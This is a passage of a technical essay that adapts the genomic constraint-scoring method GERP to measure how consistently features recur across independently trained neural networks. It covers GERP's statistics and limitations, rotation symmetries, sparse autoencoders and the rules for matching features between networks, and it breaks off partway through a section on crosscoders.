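# Scoring neural network features by how often independently trained models reproduce them: a counterpart to the genomic method GERP

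## How GERP works and what a neural network version would measure

Genomic Evolutionary Rate Profiling (GERP) is a method in comparative genomics for finding the parts of a genome that natural selection has kept from changing. It compares the DNA of many species and scores each position by how many fewer changes have accumulated there than would be expected without that selection. A large shortfall suggests that changes at that position were harmful, and so that the position does something useful, even if nobody yet knows what. Cooper, Stone and colleagues introduced the method in *Distribution and intensity of constraint in mammalian genomic sequence* (2005). Davydov, Goode and colleagues rebuilt its statistics in *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint* (2010) and ran the new version, GERP++, on the whole human genome. Biologists still use the scores.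 For example, *One Sea, Different Whales*, a study of a small population of fin whales, uses GERP scores from an alignment of 91 mammals to estimate how many probably harmful variants each whale carries.

People who study the internals of neural networks face a comparable problem. If they train the same network twice from different random starting points, the two results usually behave much alike, but only some of the features found in one turn up in the other. A counterpart to GERP would score each feature by how much more often it recurs across separately trained networks than chance predicts. The hope is that features that come from the task or the data would score high, and accidents of one training run would score low.

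### Substitutions, trees and neutral sites

A genome is a long string of four chemical letters, the bases A, C, G and T. Occasionally a copying error, called a mutation, swaps one base for another in a single individual. Most of these variants die out, but a few spread until every member of the species carries them, and the change is then called a substitution. When a mutation has no effect on survival or reproduction, chance alone determines whether it spreads. This process is called drift, and over millions of years it produces substitutions at a fairly steady rate. A position where no mutation affects survival or reproduction is called a neutral site. A mutation that lowers fitness tends to disappear because its carriers leave fewer descendants. This removal is called purifying selection, and it can be detected later as a shortage of substitutions.

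Rivas-González and Tung (2024), in *A multi-million-year natural experiment*, compare genomes to proverbs. In English, a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush; in German, a sparrow in the hand is better than a pigeon on the roof. The proverb has kept its meaning while its wording has changed. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes the same pattern as a survivorship bias, since the bases that mattered for reproduction are more likely to still be there to compare.

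To detect the shortage, GERP needs an alignment of the species' sequences and their evolutionary tree. Alignment software arranges the sequences in rows so that each column holds bases descended from the same base in the species' common ancestor. A gap marks where a species has no base in a column. The species may have lost that piece of DNA, or the sequencing may have missed it. Each branch of the tree has a length, which GERP measures in expected substitutions per neutral site. Along a branch of length 0.1, about one in ten neutral positions is expected to change.

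The longer the tree's total length, the more strongly an unchanged column suggests constraint. Human, mouse and rat together span about 0.65 neutral substitutions per site, according to Cooper and colleagues. If substitutions arrive independently at random, a neutral site has a chance of $e^{-0.65}$, or 52%, of showing no change, so perfect agreement among the three species is very weak evidence of constraint. The 34 mammals in the GERP++ analysis span 5.83 substitutions per site, which lowers the chance to $e^{-5.83}$, about 0.3%. A wholly neutral genome the size of the human genome, about three billion positions, would still contain about nine million columns unchanged by chance.

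### Scoring one position

GERP++ processes the alignment one column at a time, first removing every species that has a gap in that column. This discards some information, because a deletion is also an evolutionary event. Davydov and colleagues accept the loss because alignment errors and missing sequence also produce gaps, and nobody has a good statistical model that separates the causes. Removal also prevents one lineage's loss of a useful piece of DNA from counting against that piece in the species that kept it. When fewer than three species remain, the program gives the column no score.

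It then adds up the branch lengths of the remaining tree. The sum is the column's neutral rate, $n$, the number of substitutions expected across the remaining species if mutations in that column had no effect on fitness.

The number that the column did collect is harder to get at. Nobody can count substitutions directly, since the ancestors are gone and a base may have changed twice along a branch, or changed and changed back. GERP++ therefore estimates a single factor $r$ that stretches or shrinks the whole tree. Write $T_r$ for the trimmed tree with every branch multiplied by $r$, and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ for the bases that the $k$ remaining species have in this column. The likelihood of a given $r$ is

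$$L(r) = \Pr(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid T_r),$$

the probability that evolution along the rescaled tree would have produced exactly these bases. To compute it, the program needs a model of how readily each base turns into each other base over a given time. It uses a standard one in which the four bases may differ in frequency and swaps between chemically similar bases are more common than the rest. The calculation sums over all possible bases at each ancestral branching point, starting from the living species and working back to the root. A numerical search then finds the $r$ that makes $L(r)$ largest. An $r$ of 1 means that the column has changed at the neutral pace, and an $r$ of 0.2 that it has changed at a fifth of that pace.

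The score is the difference between the two numbers of substitutions:

$$RS = n - rn = n(1 - r).$$

RS stands for rejected substitutions, those that would have occurred under neutrality but did not. When $r$ is below 1, $1-r$ is interpreted as the fraction of substitutions expected under neutrality that selection prevented. The program caps $r$ at 3 because maximum likelihood sometimes returns an enormous or infinite $r$ for a fast-changing column. Scores therefore run from $-2n$ to $+n$.

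Suppose all 34 mammals have a base in a column, so that $n = 5.83$. If the fit gives $r = 0.2$, the column has had an estimated 1.17 substitutions and scores $5.83 \times 0.8 = 4.66$. At $r = 1$ it scores 0. At the cap of $r = 3$ it scores $5.83 \times (-2) = -11.66$, having changed far more than a neutral site would. If gaps remove enough species to bring $n$ down to 3, a column with no changes can score no more than 3, well below the 4.66 of the full column that did change. The score depends on both how strongly a position has resisted change and how much opportunity it had to change in the data. This is useful for some purposes, because a short tree is weaker evidence. Researchers who want to measure only the resistance can divide by $n$, which leaves $1-r$.

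Rejected substitutions are the difference between the number of substitutions expected at a column and the number estimated to have occurred. They do not correspond to molecular events, and Cooper and colleagues call the picture of substitutions that "would" have happened oversimplified. Their 2005 version fitted every branch of the tree separately for each column, so it estimated roughly as many parameters as the column had bases. GERP++ fits the single factor $r$ instead, which is its main statistical improvement and made the program more than a hundred times faster.

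### From positions to elements

Because those nine million columns score high by chance, a high score at a single position is weak evidence of constraint. But functional DNA mostly comes in stretches. An exon, a segment of a gene that remains in the finished genetic message, is often more than a hundred bases long. GERP++ therefore adds up the scores of neighbouring positions and reports runs with an improbably high total as constrained elements. It considers runs of 4 to 2,000 bases that begin and end on a position with a score of at least zero, and discards those whose total is low for their length. For each remaining candidate, it computes a p-value, the probability that a neutral stretch of the same length would have a total at least as high. It estimates the distribution of neutral scores from the surrounding region, excluding the parts that a preliminary pass marked as clearly constrained.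 It then accepts the candidate with the smallest p-value, discards any that overlap it, and repeats this with the remaining candidates.

The program uses a shuffling procedure to determine where to stop. It puts the columns of the alignment into random order and searches again for elements in the same way. Each column keeps its contents and score, so any element in the shuffled alignment is a run of high scores that arose by chance. The number of these runs estimates how many false elements the real alignment contains. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the real alignment yields 100,000 bases in elements and the shuffled ones yield 5,000 on average, for a confidence of 100,000/105,000, or 95.2%. The procedure assumes that columns are independent and that a region is neutral or constrained in the same way throughout, neither of which is quite true.

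With 34 mammals, Davydov and colleagues found 1,354,034 constrained elements, with an average length of 159 bases. The elements cover about 215 million bases, some 7% of the human genome. Using the shuffles, the researchers estimated that 0.86% of those bases are false positives. More than 94% of protein-coding exons overlap at least one element, which agrees with what biologists already knew about genes. But only about 16% of the elements overlap a coding exon. Most of them lie in DNA whose function is less well understood, where Davydov and colleagues acknowledge there is no gold standard to check them against.

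Estimates of how much of a genome is under constraint vary with the species compared and the method used. Ponting reports an estimate, from 240 placental mammals, that at least 11.6% of the human genome is under constraint, although the analysis could locate only about a third of that to the exact base. The total ranged from 239 to 367 million bases when other species replaced the human as the reference. A recurrence score for a network would likely also depend on which networks are compared and which one is the reference.

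### How much depends on the neutral rate

Every GERP score is calculated by subtracting from $n$, so an error in the neutral rate affects every score. The rate is hard to estimate. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues measured divergence in apparently neutral DNA within four groups of closely related species, and scaled each figure up to the full tree of 29 mammals. The estimates for the whole tree ranged from 3.17 neutral substitutions per site, based on the apes (including humans), to 4.66, based on the lemurs. Their analysis used the average of the four estimates, 3.85. The lowest estimate is 18% below that average and the highest is 21% above it.

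The two GERP papers differ somewhat on how much an error in the neutral rate matters. Cooper and colleagues raised the rate by 10% and found that the shuffling step largely compensated by raising the score threshold from 8.5 to 10.0. At the higher threshold, the program found a similar number of constrained bases with similar confidence, and they concluded that GERP is robust to errors in the rate. Davydov and colleagues ran the same test on GERP++ with a far larger data set, again holding the false-positive rate fixed, and found a larger effect. Changing the neutral rate by 5% or 10% changed the number of constrained bases by about 8% or 15%, respectively. Overestimating the rate leads the program to find too much constraint, and underestimating it leads to too little.

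If $n$ rises from 5.83 to 6.41 in the example above and the estimated number of substitutions stays the same, the constrained column's score rises from 4.66 to 5.25, and a perfectly neutral column scores 0.58 instead of 0. Much of such a uniform shift cancels out in the p-values, because they compare each element with its own region. But the shift also moves positions across the zero line, which determines where an element can begin and end, and this probably accounts for part of the remaining sensitivity. Neither test went beyond a 10% change, which is less than the spread among the 2005 estimates.

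Neutral sites are also hard to identify. GERP++ took its branch lengths from fourfold degenerate sites, positions in genes where any of the four bases yields the same protein, so mutations there should not matter. Christmas, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting mammalian synonymous site conservation in light of the unwanted transcript hypothesis*, examined 2.6 million of these sites across 240 mammals and found significant conservation at 20.8% of them. Some of this conservation looks like the result of selection, for example at sites next to the points where cells splice RNA. The rest seems to include other causes, since certain genes that guide embryonic development seem to have low mutation rates, and a bias in DNA repair during recombination favours G and C over A and T. A site may stay the same because selection removed changes or because few arose, and a GERP score alone cannot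 distinguish the two.

If sites assumed to be neutral have changed more slowly than truly neutral sites would, the estimated neutral rate is too low and GERP understates constraint, which is at least a cautious error. For networks, the corresponding error could overstate or understate constraint, and there is no class of features that everyone agrees is neutral.

### Where GERP misses functional sites

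GERP gives its highest scores to sites that have been functional in nearly all the species for nearly all of their history. Many functional sites are younger than that, or have lost their function in some lineages. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammals and found that more closely related species shared more constrained DNA outside genes. This is a sign that such DNA gains and loses its function quickly, a process geneticists call turnover.

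Huber, Kim and Lohmueller (2020), in *Population genetic models of GERP scores suggest pervasive turnover of constrained sites*, measured how turnover affects GERP's accuracy on simulated genomes, where they knew which sites were functional. Each site switched at random between functional and non-functional as it passed down a tree of 36 mammals. They used Rands and colleagues' estimated rates of 2.48 losses of function and 0.19 gains per unit of branch length, which in the long run leave about 7% of sites functional. Among sites scoring above 5.5, close to the maximum of 6.18, the share that were neutral in humans rose from 15.9% without turnover to 61.6% with it. GERP detected sites under selection only in a group of 18 species, the primates, rodents and their relatives, at most 23% of the time. It had essentially no power to detect selection that acted only in primates or only in humans.

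The paper then fitted a mixture of neutral, always-constrained and turnover sites to the actual human scores. Including turnover sites significantly improved the fit, and the resulting model put 4.51% of the noncoding genome under purifying selection in the human lineage, mostly at turnover sites. Under that model, a GERP score above 4, a cut-off geneticists commonly use, identifies 30% of the selected noncoding sites, and 9% of the sites it identifies are neutral. Lowering the cut-off to 2 identifies 71% of the selected sites, but 42% of the sites identified are then neutral. The rate at which functional DNA turns over is disputed, and turnover is a much smaller problem for protein-coding sites, which keep their function for longer. When the simulation included turnover, adding species beyond a certain point reduced the power to find strongly selected human sites, because those sites no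 longer had the same function in the distant species. Comparing networks with varied sizes and training data might similarly make it harder to detect a feature that is useful to only some of them.

A high score is also a poor measure of how important a site is. In the same simulations, sites where mutations were only weakly harmful reached the maximum score 98.2% of the time, and sites where they were 250 times as harmful reached it every time. Purifying selection removes nearly all harmful variants in both cases, leaving too few changes to tell the sites apart. Similarly, a feature that appears in every network could be indispensable, or only slightly useful but easy to learn.

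In *Detection of nonneutral substitution rates on mammalian phylogenies*, Pollard, Hubisz and colleagues (2010) compared GERP's simple subtraction with three tests built on quite different foundations. These were a likelihood ratio test, a score test (a related test that needs less computation), and a test that uses the exact probability distribution of the number of substitutions. They simulated neutral and selected sequences for 36 mammals and counted how often each method told them apart. All four had nearly identical power. Pollard and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because GERP ignores the uncertainty in its own estimate of $r$.

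The strength of the signal made far more difference. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the tests detected 90% of single bases that changed at a tenth of the neutral rate. At three tenths of the neutral rate, single bases were harder to detect, but the tests detected 97% of three-base runs. Unlike GERP, the other tests could also look for selection within one branch of the tree, though with lower power.

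A 5% rate of false alarms sounds comfortable and is not, because neutral sites vastly outnumber constrained ones. If a fraction $\gamma$ of sites is under selection, and a test flags a fraction $\alpha$ of the neutral sites and a fraction $1-\beta$ of the selected ones, then the share of false finds among everything it flags is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\gamma)}{\alpha(1-\gamma) + (1-\beta)\gamma}.$$

Pollard and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 5.3% in the regions they studied. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $1-\beta$ at 90%, about half of the flagged sites are false. The same arithmetic applies to any search through many network features when only a few recur for an interesting reason.

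### Networks, seeds and features

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in a sequence of layers. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error with a quantity called the loss, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights start out random, and the examples usually come in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Here, independently trained networks are those that start from different random weights and have no trained ancestor in common, though they often share the same data and architecture (the arrangement of layers).

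When the network processes an input, each unit, or neuron, in a layer has a numerical value called its activation. The layer's activations form a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French or an image containing a curve. Sometimes a single neuron tracks the property. Often the property corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons, or to a dimension that researchers recover by factorising a table of activations.

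Researchers commonly look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers read latents as candidate features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for example, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time, and each SAE had a different random seed. On average, a latent from one dictionary reappeared in about three quarters of the others. The network had not changed, so all of this disagreement is extraction noise, which is disagreement that comes from the tool. Extraction noise sets a stability ceiling. If a feature reappears in only 75% of repeated extractions from one network, we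 should not expect to observe it in more than about 75% of different networks, even if all of them have it.

Comparing networks also requires a rule for deciding when a feature in one network corresponds to, or matches, a feature in another. Recurrence, which many papers call universality, is how consistently a feature has a match across independently trained networks. Because almost any feature will have a passable match in a large enough dictionary, raw recurrence needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the recurrence expected if some stated cause, such as training or a real correspondence, were absent.

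The idea that recurrence might distinguish features predates the current tools. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported that networks trained from different starting points reliably learn some features but not others, and that groups of neurons in different networks sometimes span the same small subspace even when no individual neurons match. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, without correcting for chance. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, added a baseline. They took a neuron's highest correlation in each of several other models and averaged these across the models. To get the neuron's excess correlation, they subtracted the same average computed after a random rotation had mixed the neurons in the other model's layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025)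 applies this measure to successive training checkpoints.

### Which parts of GERP have a counterpart

Excess correlation, like a GERP score, compares an observed quantity with an expected one, but the sign is reversed. Neutral sites change over time, so GERP gives higher scores to sites that have changed less than expected. Unrelated networks start with no trained features to preserve, and their features match only by chance under the baseline, so excess correlation gives higher scores to features that match more than expected. The two forms are equivalent if a failure to find a match is treated as the counterpart of a substitution, because expected failures minus observed failures equals observed matches minus expected matches. The scores still have different interpretations, since agreement among mammals is conservation of something they inherited, while agreement among unrelated networks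 is convergence, in which they arrive at the same result separately.

For the same reason, the evolutionary tree has no direct counterpart. GERP needs the tree because mammal species are not independent. Two closely related monkeys share most of their history, and the short branches between them add little to $n$. Independently trained networks share no such history, so each can count once. A tree becomes relevant again for models that developers have derived from one another. *LLM DNA* (2025) presents one for language models, built from their behaviour using neighbour-joining, a standard method for evolutionary trees.

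The biological forces, selection and drift, are harder to carry over to neural networks. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, performs a kind of selection on a network's parameters, with the random choice of training examples as the source of variation. But an ordinary training run contains only one network, so there is no population from which harmful variants could disappear. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) tests for drift directly. Drifting weights should often travel a long way and end up near where they began. The experimenters found no such weights in a typical run, and the paper concludes that naive neutral drift is an unlikely explanation of the movement.

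GERP's last stage joins neighbouring positions into elements, which depends on DNA having an order. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Latent 512 is no closer in meaning to latent 513 than to any other, so adding up neighbouring scores would achieve nothing. Groups of features that span a common subspace might take the place of elements, but defining them would require a criterion other than adjacency.

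| Part of GERP | Proposed counterpart in networks | In doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Species | An independently trained network | No |
| Site in the reference genome | A feature in one reference network | Partly: the extraction tool affects which features appear |
| Column of the alignment | The feature's matches in the other networks | Partly: the result depends on the matching rule |
| Gap | A network in which the tool failed to recover the feature | Yes: this looks the same as a network that lacks the feature |
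| Substitution | Failure to find a match | Yes: no earlier state exists from which the feature changed |
| Evolutionary tree | None for independent networks; a family tree for derived models, as in *LLM DNA* | Yes |
| Neutral rate, $n$ | Failures to match that the baseline predicts | Yes: no agreed class of neutral features exists |
| Scaling factor, $r$ | Observed failures divided by expected failures | No, given a baseline |
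| Rejected substitutions, $n(1-r)$ | Expected minus observed failures; the nearest published measure is the excess correlation of Gurnee and colleagues | Partly: the arithmetic carries over, the reading as selection may not |
| Shuffled columns | Randomly rotated neurons or another randomised comparison | Partly: shuffling tests runs of sites, rotation tests single neurons |
| Constrained element | A group of features that span a shared subspace | Yes: features have no natural order |
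| Purifying selection | Pressure from the training loss | Yes |
| Drift | Change in the weights that leaves the loss unaffected | Yes |
| Turnover | Features that only some architectures or data sets produce | Partly: the difference need not arise through descent |

No published study appears to apply the full GERP method to neural networks. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) applies evolutionary statistics to a related question, comparing the harm that mutations do to organisms with the harm that removing or altering components does to AI systems. It covers the design of architectures such as the Transformer, not the features that a trained network has learned. The work on universal neurons does concern learned features and subtracts a chance level, but it uses no tree, no estimated rate and no procedure for joining features into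 larger units.

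## Deciding when two networks have the same feature

GERP starts from an alignment, in which software has already matched the corresponding bases of different species. The software relies on the order of the bases. A stretch of mouse DNA resembles the related human stretch over hundreds of bases, and the clear matches on either side fix the position of the doubtful ones between them. The features of a network have no order, and two independently trained networks have no common ancestor. A researcher therefore has to choose a rule for matching features between networks, and different rules can give very different answers for the same pair.

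### Why networks have no shared coordinates

Consider a layer that computes $\sigma(Wx)$ from an input $x$, where $W$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. The next layer multiplies the result by its own weights, $V$. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

$$VP^{\top}\sigma(PWx) = VP^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx) = V\sigma(Wx),$$

so the reordered network gives the same output for every input. A layer of 512 neurons has $512!$ possible orders, more than $10^{1166}$, and random starting weights favour none of them. Neuron 40 in one network has no special relation to neuron 40 in another.

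Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also allow their internal vectors to be rotated without changing what the network computes. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds to. Suppose we multiply everything that layers write to the stream by a rotation $R$, and multiply by $R^{\top}$ whenever a layer reads it. Since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity matrix, every layer receives the same input as before. Before each read, the network rescales the vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. The rescaling also multiplies each coordinate by an adjustable gain, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) notes that these gains can be moved into the neighbouring weights before the rotation.

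The neurons inside a layer do not have this freedom. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and rotating before ReLU is not the same as rotating after it. For example, rotating $(1,-1)$ by 90 degrees gives $(1,1)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1,0)$, which the same rotation turns into $(0,1)$.

Training might still settle on similar axes every time. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this on image networks trained from different seeds. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one and measured how well the pairs correlated, then randomly rotated one network's activations and paired them again. In convolutional networks, the rotation lowered the correlation in nearly every layer. The largest difference they report is 202%, which makes sense only as a percentage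 of the rotated score, so the original score would be about three times as high. In vision transformers, the rotation made no detectable difference. Individual neurons are therefore a reasonable unit for matching convolutional networks, but the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream probably are not.

### Correlating activations on the same inputs

One way around the problem is to ignore where a feature lies and compare when it is active. The researcher runs the same text through both networks and records the two features' activations, $a_t$ and $b_t$, on each token $t$ (a word or piece of a word). The Pearson correlation is

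$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}.$$

This formula does not use activation-space coordinates, so it does not matter if they differ between the networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched the neurons of image networks this way, and later researchers applied the idea to SAE latents. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with Mamba, a language model with a quite different design. For each Pythia latent, it took the highest correlation with any of the about 590,000 latents across Mamba's 24 layers.

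The rule requires both networks to divide the input in the same way. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models that split text into the same tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by advancing through each model's tokens until all the models had covered the same text, then recording the activations at that point.

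It also needs a lot of text. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for most of their comparisons. In a sample of that size, a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would appear two or three times, so a correlation computed from those events would mostly reflect chance.

Even with plenty of text, correlation measures co-occurrence, which can differ from similarity in meaning. In a collection of cookbooks, a latent for recipes and a latent for units of volume would correlate strongly. Lan and colleagues found that pairs whose strongest tokens were spaces, punctuation or padding lowered their later similarity scores, so they removed those pairs. They also required the two latents to share a keyword among their five strongest tokens, and removed cases in which several latents were matched to the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. Wang and colleagues inspected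 matched pairs by hand and found that a higher correlation did not always mean a closer meaning, which they attribute to differences in the features' complexity.

### Comparing directions

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction. The second rule compares two decoder directions $u$ and $v$ through their cosine,

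$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It needs no text at all. For two SAEs trained on one network it is a sensible measure, because both dictionaries use that network's coordinates. Across networks, the cosine means little unless something ties the coordinates together. If one network has 512 dimensions and the other has 768, it is not even defined.

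In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.044 when $d=512$. The largest of $m$ such cosines is a little below $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions, the formula gives 0.19, and the expected maximum is just under 0.18. If the activation spaces of two networks of this size differ by a random rotation, the best cosine for each latent should be about 0.18, even when every feature in one network also exists in the other.

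### Fitting a rotation first

The obvious repair is to estimate the rotation from data. Put the first network's activations on many tokens into the columns of a matrix $X$, and the second network's activations on the same tokens into $Y$. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert RX-Y\rVert_F,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The problem has an exact solution, which *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) uses to align language models. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, splits $YX^{\top}$ into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and then $R=UV^{\top}$. (Strictly, this allows reflections as well as rotations.) The researcher can now compare $Ru$ with $v$.

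McCann tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, each trained from a different seed. He trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. The measure was explained variance,

$$EV = 1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x_t$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and returning the average activation every time scores 0. Without a rotation, the mean score at different points in the network ran from 0.75 down to −2.11, and it was below zero from the layer numbered 2 onwards. In other words, the SAE did worse than the average. After a single fitted rotation, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

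The coordinates also move during a single training run. An SAE from step 143,000 does not directly fit activations from step 3,000, and the same is true in reverse. In McCann's one test on Pythia, at one layer, transfer between these checkpoints scored −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after.

The recovery is less informative about individual features than it looks, because an SAE can evidently reconstruct almost any data with the right mean and covariance. On a much smaller transformer, trained to track nested brackets, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from models trained with other seeds.

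In a second test, which bears more directly on recurrence, McCann ran one SAE on two networks and correlated each latent's activations across them. For Pythia, the mean correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. The share of latents correlating above 0.5 was at most 8% without the rotation and 15% to 51% with it, depending on the layer. Reconstruction recovers almost completely with the rotation, but in most layers, most individual latents may not.

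Part of the shortfall could come from the fitting. A single rotation is fitted to the whole layer, and the sum of squares gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. A feature that is active on few tokens hardly affects the fit, so the rotation may misalign it. The true relation between two networks may also include stretching or bending. Kapoor and colleagues found that an unrestricted linear map improved only modestly on a rotation, but *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) reports that an invertible neural network aligned different seeds of BERT, an older language model, better than the other invertible maps tried. However, a sufficiently flexible map can create the agreement it is supposed to detect. Even with a rotation, Kapoor and colleagues found high alignment between the first layers of untrained convolutional networks, because those layers are still nearly linear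 functions of the same image.

Some methods avoid fitting a rotation. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses the vocabulary as a common coordinate system, describing each weight vector by its relation to every vocabulary entry. It then correlates these descriptions between BERT models trained from different seeds. Layers mostly aligned with the same layer in the other model.

Lan and colleagues instead compared relations within each dictionary. (McCann mistakenly lists their paper among those that rely on decoder cosine.) After pairing latents by activation correlation, they measured how well the two sets of decoder directions agreed, using scores that are unaffected by rotation. One score, SVCCA, finds the combinations of dimensions in each set that correlate best and averages those correlations. Comparing a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with one of the larger Gemma-2-9B gave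 an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 when they shuffled the pairs. A score based on the distances between features was much lower, at 0.195, though still far above its shuffled value of 0.0004. These scores measure the set of retained pairs as a whole and do not identify which latents match. They can also be low when the paired latents have similar activations. Lan and colleagues describe pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

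### A conflict in the Pythia results

McCann concludes that the rotation between two seeds is a uniform random draw from all possible rotations, but another of his results is hard to reconcile with this. He trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and compared their decoder directions. The mean best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and in intermediate layers at least 99% of latents had a partner above 0.5. Random directions in a space of this size should reach only about 0.18.

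The two figures appear to use the same coordinates. The paper describes no rotation before the cosine comparison, so each decoder direction is in its own network's original coordinates. McCann fitted the rotation on activations from the same residual streams, also in their original coordinates. The distance of a rotation from the identity satisfies

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\operatorname{tr}R,$$

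where $\operatorname{tr}R/d$ is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. For a random rotation the trace is close to zero, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1024}=32$, and McCann measured 31.99. If latents with a cosine of 0.92 were really the same features, and were spread evenly through the space, the trace would be about 471 and the distance about 9.

McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. This does not remove the conflict, because the decoder reconstructs activations in the same space that the encoder reads from, so rotating the activations also rotates the decoder directions.

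McCann may have applied the rotation before computing the cosines and left this out of the description, in which case 0.9 is a real result about features. The other likely explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights. Latent 17 would then start with the same direction in every SAE, and if training moved it only a little, the cosine would stay high whatever the networks had learned. McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialized. The Pythia data came to only 65,536 tokens, so limited movement is plausible. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also found that SAEs reach low reconstruction loss long before decoder directions from different seeds agree any better than random ones.

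The second explanation is easy to test. If it is right, matched latents will mostly have the same index, and the high cosines will disappear when each SAE starts from its own seed. Until someone checks this, the 0.9 figure is poor evidence that features recur. The findings that direct transfer fails and that rotation repairs it do not depend on that figure.

The claim that the rotation is uniformly random also needs more support, and McCann asks readers to examine it in a summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. A distance of 32 shows only that the trace is near zero, and any reordering that moves every coordinate would give the same distance. McCann ruled out a simple reordering and found that the rotation's eigenvalues are distributed like those of a random rotation, but some highly structured rotations also have evenly spread eigenvalues. Whether the rotation is random hardly matters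 for matching features, since any large rotation makes the unrotated cosine useless.

### One partner or several

After computing the similarity of every pair of features, the researcher has to choose which ones to match. Best match pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other network. Several features can then share a partner, and the result depends on which network the matching starts from. One-to-one assignment uses each feature at most once and maximizes total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. It also pairs features that have no real counterpart, so the researcher must then discard pairs below a similarity threshold. When the two networks have different numbers of features, Kapoor and colleagues use soft matching, which lets a feature divide its weight among several partners.

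The following correlations are invented. Network A has four latents, and we look for them in network B.

| Latent in A | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Month names | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| January | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Closing brackets | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Best match pairs both month names and January with B2. One-to-one assignment can use B2 only once, so it pairs January with B2 and month names with B3, because $0.74+0.55$ is more than $0.78+0.30$. A stricter version of best match requires each latent to be the other's best match, which pairs month names with B2 and leaves January without a partner.

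| Threshold | Best match | One-to-one | Mutual best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | French | French | French |
| 0.7 | French, months, January | French, January | French, months |
| 0.5 | French, months, January | French, months, January | French, months |
| 0.4 | All four | All four | French, months, brackets |

At a threshold of 0.7, half of A's latents recur under both one-to-one assignment and mutual best match, but not the same half. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 changes the bracket latent from missing to recurring, although neither network has changed. These differences would affect every column of a GERP-style score.

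Researchers seldom have a principled way to set the threshold for a match. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has one for SAEs trained on the same network. It runs the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and requires both runs to choose the same partner with a cosine above 0.7. That cut-off excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the two runs disagree. This justification for 0.7 does not extend to activation correlations or to cosines computed after a fitted rotation.

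### Training one dictionary on several networks

Matching would be unnecessary if all the networks shared a dictionary from the start. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of several networks at once. In the form that *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives for two networks, it computes

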